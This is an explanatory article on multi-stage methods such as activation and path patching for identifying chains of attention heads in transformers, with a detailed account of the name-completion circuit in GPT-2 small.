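# Multi-stage methods for finding functional attention heads in transformers

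## How does one attention head influence another?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current position. Even a small model can have more than a hundred heads, and some behaviours need several of them in sequence. A head in one layer writes information at one position in the text, and that information affects what a head in a later layer does. Multi-stage methods are used to find such chains. A researcher finds one set of heads, uses it to work out which heads to test next, and usually names each set after what it seems to do ("previous-token heads", "name mover heads"). These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow.

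### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has a few hundred numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a group of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

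Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector they read rather than replacing it. The vector at any position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have written there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

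After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must bring anything the model uses from earlier in the text to the last position.

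### What a head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has four matrices of learned weights, and it uses three of them to read:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at the current position, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value at each position $j$ up to and including the current one. The head multiplies its query with every key (a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way). Softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by its fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

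$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The formulas omit a scaling constant and the normalisation before each layer. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. These computations are separate enough that a researcher can freeze the attention weights and study only what the head copies.

Each head works with a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use different parts and never interact. But what a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 9. The later head only needs a reading matrix that picks up the directions in which the earlier one wrote.

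### Three routes from one head to another

A head reads its input through three matrices (query, key and value), so an upstream head (the sender) can influence a downstream head (the receiver) in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. The examples for Q- and V-composition come from GPT-2 small completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a case that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed.

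- **Through the query.** The sender writes at the receiver's own position and so changes what the receiver matches against: some heads write information about the repeated name at the last word, and later heads with that information in their queries attend less to "John".
- **Through the key.** The sender writes at an earlier position and changes which queries that position matches: a previous-token head marks each position with the token that came just before it.
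- **Through the value.** The sender again writes at an earlier position, but changes what the receiver carries away from it: one head writes the location of the first "John" at the second "John", and a later head that attends to the second "John" brings this location to the end of the sentence.

The query and key routes change the receiver's attention pattern, but the value route does not. Two heads joined by the value route behave much like one larger head with the combined pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, where $h_1$ is the sender and $h_2$ the receiver. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head.

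It is possible to look for these connections in the weights without running the model on any text. For the key route, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices through which one head writes by those through which the other compares, and measured the size of the product relative to its parts:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

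$W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, $W_{OV}$ combines the output and value matrices, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score that random matrices would get is subtracted from the measured score. The first diagram for a two-layer model without MLPs showed only one significant type of connection, from one first-layer head into the keys of several second-layer heads. A bug was later found in the code behind that diagram. The corrected version keeps the main connection but shows more composition than first reported, including another first-layer head that feeds two of the same second-layer heads.

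### The smallest chain: previous-token head and induction head

The receivers in that two-layer model were induction heads. An induction head and a previous-token head form the smallest known chain, which predicts how repeated text will continue. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it at length. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each name a single token, the sequence has the form A B … A, and B is a good guess for the next token. The two heads produce that guess as follows.

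1. At B, the previous-token head attends one position back and writes a mark into the residual stream that identifies A as the preceding token. The stream at B now holds both B itself and this mark.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A. Its key matrix reads the marks and largely ignores the tokens they sit on, so the key that matches is the one at B.
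3. The induction head attends to B, and its value and output matrices copy what they find there, which raises the logit of B.

None of this depends on which tokens A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, the induction heads still attended to the right places. A one-layer model cannot do this, because all its heads read the stream before any of them has written to it. Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by letting every head mix the preceding position's key into the current one, which supplies the one-step shift without a second head. One-layer models then became markedly better at predicting later tokens from earlier ones (in-context learning), an improvement they otherwise lack.

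The term "induction head" covers more than the mechanism described above. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. This definition doesn't require a previous-token head. In GPT-2, they report evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's positional embedding. The induction head's query shifts that embedding one position forward, so the head attends to B. Two induction heads can therefore depend on different earlier heads, through different routes.

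The evidence is also stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all in-context learning, as the team measured it. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they described the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. Chris Olah, an author of both papers, wrote in February 2023 that a number of other researchers had since reproduced the general results about induction heads.

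### Activation patching and the logit difference

Weights can show that two heads are able to communicate. To test whether they do so on a given prompt, researchers intervene on the model, usually with activation patching, which replaces one internal value with its value from another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the output of every head. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output with the saved one. If this shifts the model's prediction back towards "Paris", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

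The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda put it on a scale where 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With invented numbers, if the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after the patch, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25. A head that raises the logits of all cities equally doesn't change the difference, which makes the measure useful for studying how the model picks this city. Zhang and Nanda also found that using probability instead can miss heads that work against the right answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) repeats their advice.

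Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the original direction denoising. Noising tests whether a value is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can miss different heads, although people tend to treat them as mirror images. In the induction pair, restoring the induction head's clean output should bring back the prediction even if the previous-token head is still corrupted, because the saved output already includes that head's contribution. Denoising the later head can therefore succeed without revealing the earlier one. Noising can miss a head when either of two heads is enough on its own, because corrupting only one of them changes nothing.

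### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation means removing a head's contribution and seeing what stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda count it as patching with a different replacement value, though some authors treat it as a separate method. Viewing it as patching makes it easier to see why the choice of value matters.

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as if it were constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still offers the method for cases where no matched prompt exists, with a warning that it puts the network outside its normal range of states.

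*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, one name always occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

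*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another actual prompt. When that prompt is the matched corrupted one, this is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resample ablation because it keeps the model closer to its normal states and lets the researcher choose which fact to change. It can't detect heads that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find heads that deal with the person, but not heads that would respond in the same way to any political leader.

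These choices alter which heads a study finds. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts to GPT-2 small, swapping a name and adding random noise to the name's vector, and found different heads with each. With noise, one early head that helps with the task on normal prompts appeared to harm it, probably because the noise had disrupted the head's usual attention.

### Direct and indirect effects

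A head's direct effect is the effect its output has on the logits without passing through any other head. The output stays in the residual stream at the last position until the final matrix maps it to logits. (Wang and colleagues also count routes through MLPs as direct.) A head's indirect effect is whatever it causes by changing the queries, keys or values of later heads. Ordinary activation patching lets every later component respond to the change, so it measures the total effect and doesn't show which heads passed it on. Suppose that patching head 1 changes both the answer and head 2. Head 1 may work entirely through head 2, or it may act on the answer directly while head 2 only amplifies the signal. Distinguishing these cases requires path patching, which alters only the connection from one chosen head to another.

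Indirect effects can also hide a head's importance. After an ablation, later heads sometimes compensate for part of the lost contribution, so the change in output understates how much the ablated head contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 measurement in which this compensation made up about 70% of the loss.

In the induction pair, the previous-token head affects the prediction only indirectly. It writes to the vector at B, while the model predicts from the vector at the second A. However much the prediction depends on the previous-token head, ranking heads by direct effect would not reveal its role. A researcher could find the induction head that way, but would then need to trace what feeds that head's keys to find the previous-token head's role.

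## How does a multi-stage search choose the next heads?

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to trace a head's inputs. They start with a receiver they know matters, try each earlier head as a possible sender, and measure how much the model's answer depends on that one connection. The senders with the largest effects become the receivers in the next stage.

### Path patching, pass by pass

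The method needs a clean prompt, a matched corrupted prompt, one sender and at least one receiver. Strictly speaking, the receiver is a single input of a later head (its query, key or value) at a chosen position in the text. It can also be the final state of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the same outputs.
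3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save the query, key or value that the receiver computes under these conditions.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receiver's query, key or value with the saved one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

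The third pass, which ordinary activation patching lacks, holds the other heads' outputs fixed, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the fourth pass only converts that state into logits, and the result is the sender's direct effect.

The two saved runs can be reused for every sender, but the last two passes have to be repeated for each one. A receiver in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 108 possible senders in earlier layers. Testing them all takes 218 passes for one pair of prompts, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

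### Scores, cutoffs and when to stop

A simple score is the relative change in the logit difference:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{clean}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of −50% means that the model loses half its preference for the right answer when this one connection carries corrupted information. A positive score means that the connection normally reduces that preference, so a researcher who looks only for drops will miss it.

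In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted results, as Zhang and Nanda do. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, and the corrupted prompt gives −4. The drop is 50% of the clean value but 25% of the gap, so a cutoff from one study doesn't apply to one that uses a different score.

Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs also gives small shifts large scores when the gap is small. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that recognises which sprays of particles in a collider come from top quarks. Their clean and corrupted runs had average logit differences of 0.021 and 0.089, a gap of 0.068. One head scored 4.25 on a scale where 1 means full recovery, but this is a shift of only about 0.29 in the logit difference. The corrupted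 inputs also looked slightly more like top quarks than the clean ones, so the positive score means that patching the head moved the output away from the top-quark answer. Rai and Ganguly nevertheless treat this head as the main source of the signal. The head also ranks first when they ablate heads one at a time, which supports its importance, but the patching score alone would be a weak basis for the claim.

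After scoring the sender heads, the researcher keeps either every head whose effect exceeds a threshold or the k heads with the strongest effects (top-k selection). The method does not determine the threshold or k. At one point in their search, Wang and colleagues kept eight heads with effects above 2% and described the choice as arbitrary.

Tan and colleagues also give an explicit stopping rule. They wanted to know which heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, need full attention and which could switch to a more efficient kind. They first patched in each head's corrupted output while holding later attention outputs at their clean values. The heads with large direct effects served as the first receivers. They then found senders by path patching, treated those senders as the next receivers, and repeated the step until new contributions vanished. For retrieving information from long texts,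 this took about two rounds.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a model has four heads of interest. A acts first, B and C act in a later layer, and D acts last. The logit difference on clean prompts is 4.0, and the researcher keeps any head whose connection changes this difference by at least 20%.

| Stage | Connection tested | Logit difference after patching | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
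| 1 | D to the output | 1.0 | −75% | Keep D |
| 2 | B to D's query | 2.0 | −50% | Keep B |
| 2 | C to D's query | 3.6 | −10% | Drop C |
| 3 | A to B's value | 2.4 | −40% | Keep A |

If no sender to A reaches 20%, the search ends with A, B and D. With a cutoff of 5%, the researcher would also have kept C and then looked for its senders.

The table supports the individual links better than it supports the chain they seem to form, in which information from A passes through B and determines where D attends. When the researcher patches B's value in stage 3, B's altered output reaches everything after B. The 40% therefore includes any effect B has on the answer through paths that bypass D. B might pass the information from A to some other head and pass something unrelated to D.

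### From separate links to a whole chain

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, dealt with this problem by patching along the chain. They trained a small transformer on puzzles, with two layers to process the prompt and two to generate the answer. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and shows what some functions do to them (one might swap its two neighbours, for example). The model must then apply a function to a new combination of symbols. It solved 98% of puzzles it had not seen in training.

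Their search ran backward from the head that contributed most to the right answer's logits, which they called the output head. To test a chain from A through B to C, they recorded A's effect on B with B's other inputs set to their averages, then patched the result into B and measured what changed at C. A chain of length N takes N + 1 passes. They found an early head whose information enters a second head through its values and then reaches the output head through its keys.

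They scored these tests by whether the output head still attended to the token that the model should write next. This score suits the study of what influences one head's attention, but it measures the model's answer only indirectly.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any number of paths at once. The researcher proposes which paths matter for a behaviour, then runs the model with the original input on those paths and a different input on all others. Each path gets its own copy of the input, so the same head can receive the original text on one path and the replacement on another. If the proposed paths are the right ones, the output should hardly change.

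Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on the induction pair in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the textbook account, the induction heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head, and their queries and values depend only on the token at the position where each is computed. They restricted the model to these dependencies and measured how closely it matched the original model's prediction error on each token. The textbook account scored 28%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing.

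Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Adding those paths raised the figure to 49%. The gains came mostly through the values (from 64% to 86%) and the queries (from 49% to 73%). The keys improved only from 53% to 56%, which suggested that the induction heads also use tokens further back than the preceding one.

This procedure tests and refines an explanation, but it doesn't search for heads by itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already picked out the previous-token head and the two induction heads by inspecting attention patterns. They could tell from the poor scores which part of the explanation was wrong, but they had to propose the missing paths themselves.

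### When two heads carry the same signal

In a variant of the invented example, B and C carry the same signal to D, and either is enough. This can happen when one copy of the signal moves nearly all of D's attention to the right token, so a second copy adds almost nothing. Patching either head alone leaves the logit difference at 4.0, so both score zero. The search stops after stage 1 with only D found, and the researcher never tests A, although the answer may depend on it completely.

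Patching B and C together would reveal both, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which heads to combine. A hundred candidate senders form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups. Wang and colleagues met a version of this problem in the name-completion task. When they ablated the main heads that write the answer, other heads wrote it instead. The team found these heads only by repeating the search after the ablation.

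Tang and colleagues ablated one sender at a time to test whether it was necessary, and kept one sender at a time, ablating the rest, to test whether it was sufficient. In the invented example, keeping only B would leave the logit difference at 4.0, so the sufficiency test would pick out B, and likewise C. This test can also miss heads, though, when each supplies only part of the information. Keeping one head at a time was enough to trace the output head's keys, but its queries depended on several early heads with different pieces of the information, so Tang and colleagues had to ablate one head at a time to trace those.

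Redundancy also makes it hard to tell why a search ended early. Tan and colleagues' search for the circuit behind long-text retrieval ended after about two rounds, so they describe the circuit as shallow. They may be right, but the search could end just as early in a deeper circuit with duplicated senders.

### Backward and forward search

The searches by Wang et al., Tan et al. and Tang et al. all start from the answer, or from a head that writes it, and work backward. Each new sender connects to a receiver already found to matter. If the score is a change in the logit difference, the search also selects each connection for its measured effect on the answer.

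A forward search starts with early heads and selects the later heads that they affect. This suits a researcher who wants to trace a piece of information, such as the fact that a name occurs twice, through the model. But a later head can respond strongly to an early one without affecting the answer, because later components may not use its output or another head may cancel it. Suppose A in the example also changes a head E, and nothing downstream uses E's output. A forward search from A would select E along with B. To rule E out, the researcher would also have to test the path from E to the model's output.

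Rai and Ganguly give an example of forward scores, but not of a full forward search. They restored one early head's clean output in a corrupted run and measured how far a later head's output moved, using the length of the difference between the output vectors before and after. The strongest early head moved its four targets by 1.19 to 1.45, and the next strongest moved the same targets by 0.85 to 0.90. These distances don't measure whether the change in the target helped the model classify anything.

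The forward scores also don't isolate direct connections, because Rai and Ganguly let the heads between source and target respond. The effect of their main early head on the last one, 1.35, could therefore pass partly or wholly through the heads in between. Rai and Ganguly also didn't use these scores to choose the heads. They had already ranked all sixteen by ablation and taken the top six, and the scores describe connections among those six.

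### Other procedures with several stages

The searches by Wang, Tan and Tang and their colleagues are conditional, meaning that the results of one stage determine what the researchers test at the next. Papers also use words like "stage" and "sequential" for procedures that aren't conditional.

In some studies, researchers choose the stages in advance and score each one separately. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that solve logic problems step by step. They divided each reasoning step into choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each part, they used separate corrupted prompts and kept the k heads with the largest effects. They labeled heads according to the position they patched. Heads that mattered at the altered fact were labeled "Read Fact" heads, and those that mattered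 just before the model named a premise were labeled "Select Premise" heads.

Nguyen and colleagues used path patching only after they had chosen the heads, to test pairs of them. A mistake in one set therefore can't distort the selection of another. However, the selection provides no evidence that the sets form a chain, so all of that evidence has to come from the pairwise tests. These tests are looser than Wang and colleagues' procedure. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the heads between sender and receiver can change, so a high score can reflect a route through a third head.

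In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) use "sequential" to mean the order of tokens. They compared a small model writing out its reasoning on arithmetic word problems with the same model answering directly. They took one head's output at each token of the written reasoning and inserted it into the direct-answer run where the answer begins. They then grouped the results by part of speech (nouns, verbs, numbers), took the top three heads from each group, and patched the combined set at once. A token's position in the reasoning does not affect which heads they test next, so this is not a conditional search either.

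A filter pipeline applies successively stricter or more compute-intensive tests to one list of heads. Rai and Ganguly's ablation ranking is one such filter, and *APP* (2025) prunes heads before path patching to save computation. The main risk is that the first test, which uses little compute, can remove a redundant head before a better test is run on it.

### How a mistake affects later stages

If a conditional search misses a head, it also misses the senders that act only through that head. For example, if a procedure finds each head in a four-head chain with 90% probability and the errors are independent, it recovers the complete chain only about 66% of the time. Redundancy would lower that rate further because it tends to hide several heads at the same stage.

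The selection rule determines what happens after a false inclusion. If a researcher keeps a head with no real effect on the answer and scores its senders by the change in the logit difference, those senders should score close to zero, and a threshold will probably reject them. Top-k selection will still keep k of them, because it returns k heads at every stage even if all the scores are noise. With k = 2 in the invented example, C stays in at stage 2 despite its score of 10%. Stage 3 then returns two senders for C, and the researcher is likely to look for a function for each.

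A fixed number of heads can still be sensible for engineering. Tan and colleagues set theirs by how many full-attention heads their compute budget allowed them to keep. But a compute budget doesn't justify stopping at a particular number when the goal is to explain how the model works.

A search can also miss heads because of how researchers interpret the ones they have already found. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, points out that path patching alone shows only which heads are important. Researchers use other evidence to decide what a head does, and that decision affects where they look next. After identifying the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues looked only for senders to those heads' queries. They had evidence that the values copy names, and they reasoned that the keys probably carry little task-specific information.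 The shortcut was reasonable, but it meant that this stage of the search did not cover senders that act through the keys.

The order of the tests can also matter. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, tests a method that starts with the whole model and removes components one at a time, each only if performance holds up without it. Because of early removals, this method often ended with a larger circuit than necessary. A search that adds heads has a similar weakness, because each choice limits the ones that follow.

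Readers usually can't check for such problems, because papers rarely describe the cycle of guessing, testing and revising. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they present only the final interpretation. Readers therefore usually can't tell how many chains the researchers tried before the one they published.

### What held-out prompts and random heads can check

A search through GPT-2 small compares more than a hundred heads at several stages, often through more than one input, so some of the largest scores will be large partly by chance. Measuring the selected connections again on prompts not used in the search gives a fairer estimate. In the invented example, C's 10% might fall to 2% on new prompts, or rise above the cutoff. In *Explaining the Explainer*, some of the circuits from the removal procedure failed on separate test cases, even though they were larger than those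 from the alternative method.

New prompts can't reveal a redundant pair, because patching B alone will again have zero effect. Prompts from the same templates as the old ones also don't show that the result applies more widely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, since an explanation that fits one set of inputs often fails on another.

Comparisons with random sets of heads test whether removing or keeping almost any heads might have produced the same result. When Dura and colleagues ablated one of their selected sets, the model's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 65.6% to 0%. Ablating randomly chosen heads lowered it to 37.5%. The test had only 32 problems, so these figures represent 21, 0 and 12 correct answers.

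Dura and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, in which they repeated the selection with random numbers in place of the real activations. Ablating the heads chosen this way left 4 correct answers. They suggest that this version picks out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Much of the gap between the selected and the random heads may therefore come from general fragility rather than a specific role in reasoning.

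Rai and Ganguly tested their transformer with only six heads left. They report the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six heads reached 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. This is clearly better than the average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six, though 8 of those sets did at least as well. One of the chosen heads reaches 88.6% of the full model's AUC alone, and most random sets of six will not contain it. A stricter control would keep that head in every set and randomise the other five, preferably within the same layers.

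## How was the name-completion chain in GPT-2 small found?

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause, and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. They chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They could then look for this rule inside the model, although the model could have been using a different one.

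### The prompts and the baseline

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, filled in with 100 English first names and a hand-made list of places and objects. Either name could come first, so some prompts read like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

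The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, and most of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens other than the two names. Because the logit difference compares only those two names, the search could easily miss heads that make the model predict a name at all.

The corrupted prompts were three-name sentences like those the team used for mean ablation, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". A head should therefore score highly if it carries information about which names are in the prompt or which one is repeated.

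Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Stage 1: heads that write the answer

The first receiver was the final state of the residual stream at the last word, "to". Wang and colleagues path patched from each head to this state and found that only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Corrupting the direct contribution of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output towards the right name, while corrupting that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two push the output away from that name. The team selected the heads that stood out and gave no numerical cutoff for this stage.

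The three helpful heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention from "to" on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. Across 500 prompts, the more attention a head placed on a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

That correlation comes from the same kind of sentence as the search. The team also wanted to know whether the heads copy names in general, so they calculated a *copy score* for each head from its weights:

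1. Take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to this name and nothing else.
3. Convert the result into logits with the model's final normalisation and final matrix.
4. Check whether the same name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass the check. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, and the team called them *name mover heads*. This is good evidence about what the heads write, because a name is unlikely to reach the top five of a large vocabulary by accident. But the calculation assumes full attention to the name, so it doesn't show when a head attends to one. The test also used only names, so a head that copies any kind of word would pass too, and the label may be too narrow.

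For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the team reversed the sign of the calculation to test whether the heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, and the team called them *negative name mover heads*, though researchers later relabelled 10.7. The team speculated that these heads might make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but they didn't test this.

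### Stage 2: heads that direct the name movers' attention

The next task was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues searched only the name movers' queries, and their reason for leaving out the keys is partly right. Each position in a transformer like GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the keys at the first "Mary" and the first "John" can't be affected by the second "John" or indicate which name will recur. That information has to enter at a later position.

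However, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that the name movers' keys contain information about position and about combinations of name and position, while their queries seem to contain only position. The query may therefore carry the position of the repeated name, which the model compares with the position in each key. A search through the keys might have found heads that supply this positional information.

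Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally help keep the name movers' attention away from "John", and the team called them *S-inhibition heads*, with S for subject. On average, 0.51 of their attention from "to" goes to the second "John".

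### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself (the *token signal*) or the position where it first occurred (the *position signal*). On an ordinary prompt, both signals steer attention away from the same word, so Wang and colleagues built prompts that separate them. They inserted the four heads' outputs on these prompts into a run on the original prompt. They used ordinary activation patching because path patching would have ignored how some of the later heads that write the answer depend on others.

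The table illustrates their six conditions with the example sentence. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on the original prompt.

| Source of the S-inhibition heads' outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave | Original | Unrelated name | 2.45 |
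| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave | Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave | Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice went …, Bob gave | Inverted | Unrelated name | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting the token signal alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.8, while inverting the position signal alone lowers it by about 4.5. In the fourth row, the S-inhibition heads still carry the name "John", but their position signal matches the position of "Mary" in the original prompt. The model then prefers "John". When both signals are inverted, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it originally preferred the right one.

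The two effects roughly add up, and the team summarised them in a formula:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $T$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. The formula's values are too low in all six conditions, by about 0.3 on average, so a small part of the preference for "Mary" probably doesn't depend on either signal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later used the same formula in its reference model of the task.

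Wang and colleagues showed that the position signal mattered, but not exactly what it was. They expected it to depend mainly on the distance between the two occurrences of "John". As evidence, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from prompts with extra text at the beginning, which hardly changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). This makes absolute position an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the distance matters.

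Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, which are often easier to interpret than whole heads. Three features in layer 5 mattered for the task. All three were active on repeated words, and which ones mattered depended on whether the word first appeared before or after "and".

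They tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts, and measured the logit difference on a scale where 0% means setting those outputs to zero and 100% is normal performance. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added filler text before the sentence and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, which changed the distance between them. The logit difference was still 93%. In another set, they changed only the word "and", replacing it with "alongside", and the logit difference fell to about 43%.

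The distance hypothesis is hard to reconcile with these results. The role of "and" is less clear than the first comparison suggests. Replacing it with "plus" preserved 68% and replacing it with "including" preserved only 29%, so other linking words may partly serve the same purpose. All 15 original templates join the names with "and", so Wang and colleagues couldn't have distinguished the first name in the sentence from the name before "and".

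Kissane and colleagues also found that "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. They studied the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. When "John" is the second name, information on this path lowers the name mover's attention to "John", as the label suggests. When "John" comes first, it instead raises attention to the correct answer, "Mary", which is the name after "and". The effect on the answer is similar in both cases.

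### Stage 3: heads that supply the position

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", but they mostly attend to the second "John", so some earlier head must have written that position there. Wang and colleagues path patched into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and found the largest effect through the values and no significant effect through the queries. They therefore focused on the values at the second "John", where four heads contributed to the right answer.

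The team divided these four by where they attend from the second "John":

- **Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0)** attend to the first "John".
- **Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9)** attend to "went", the token after the first "John".

To check the two labels outside the task, they gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the previous occurrence of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence. An induction head must also raise that token's logit, but the evidence for this is weaker, because 5.5 and 6.9 were only among the top 20 of the model's 144 heads on that measure.

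The heads keep these attention patterns on random sequences without any names or grammar, but this doesn't show what information they contribute when the model completes a name. To test this, the team replaced the outputs of both groups of heads with outputs from prompts where the position signal was different. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the drop was less than 8% as large.

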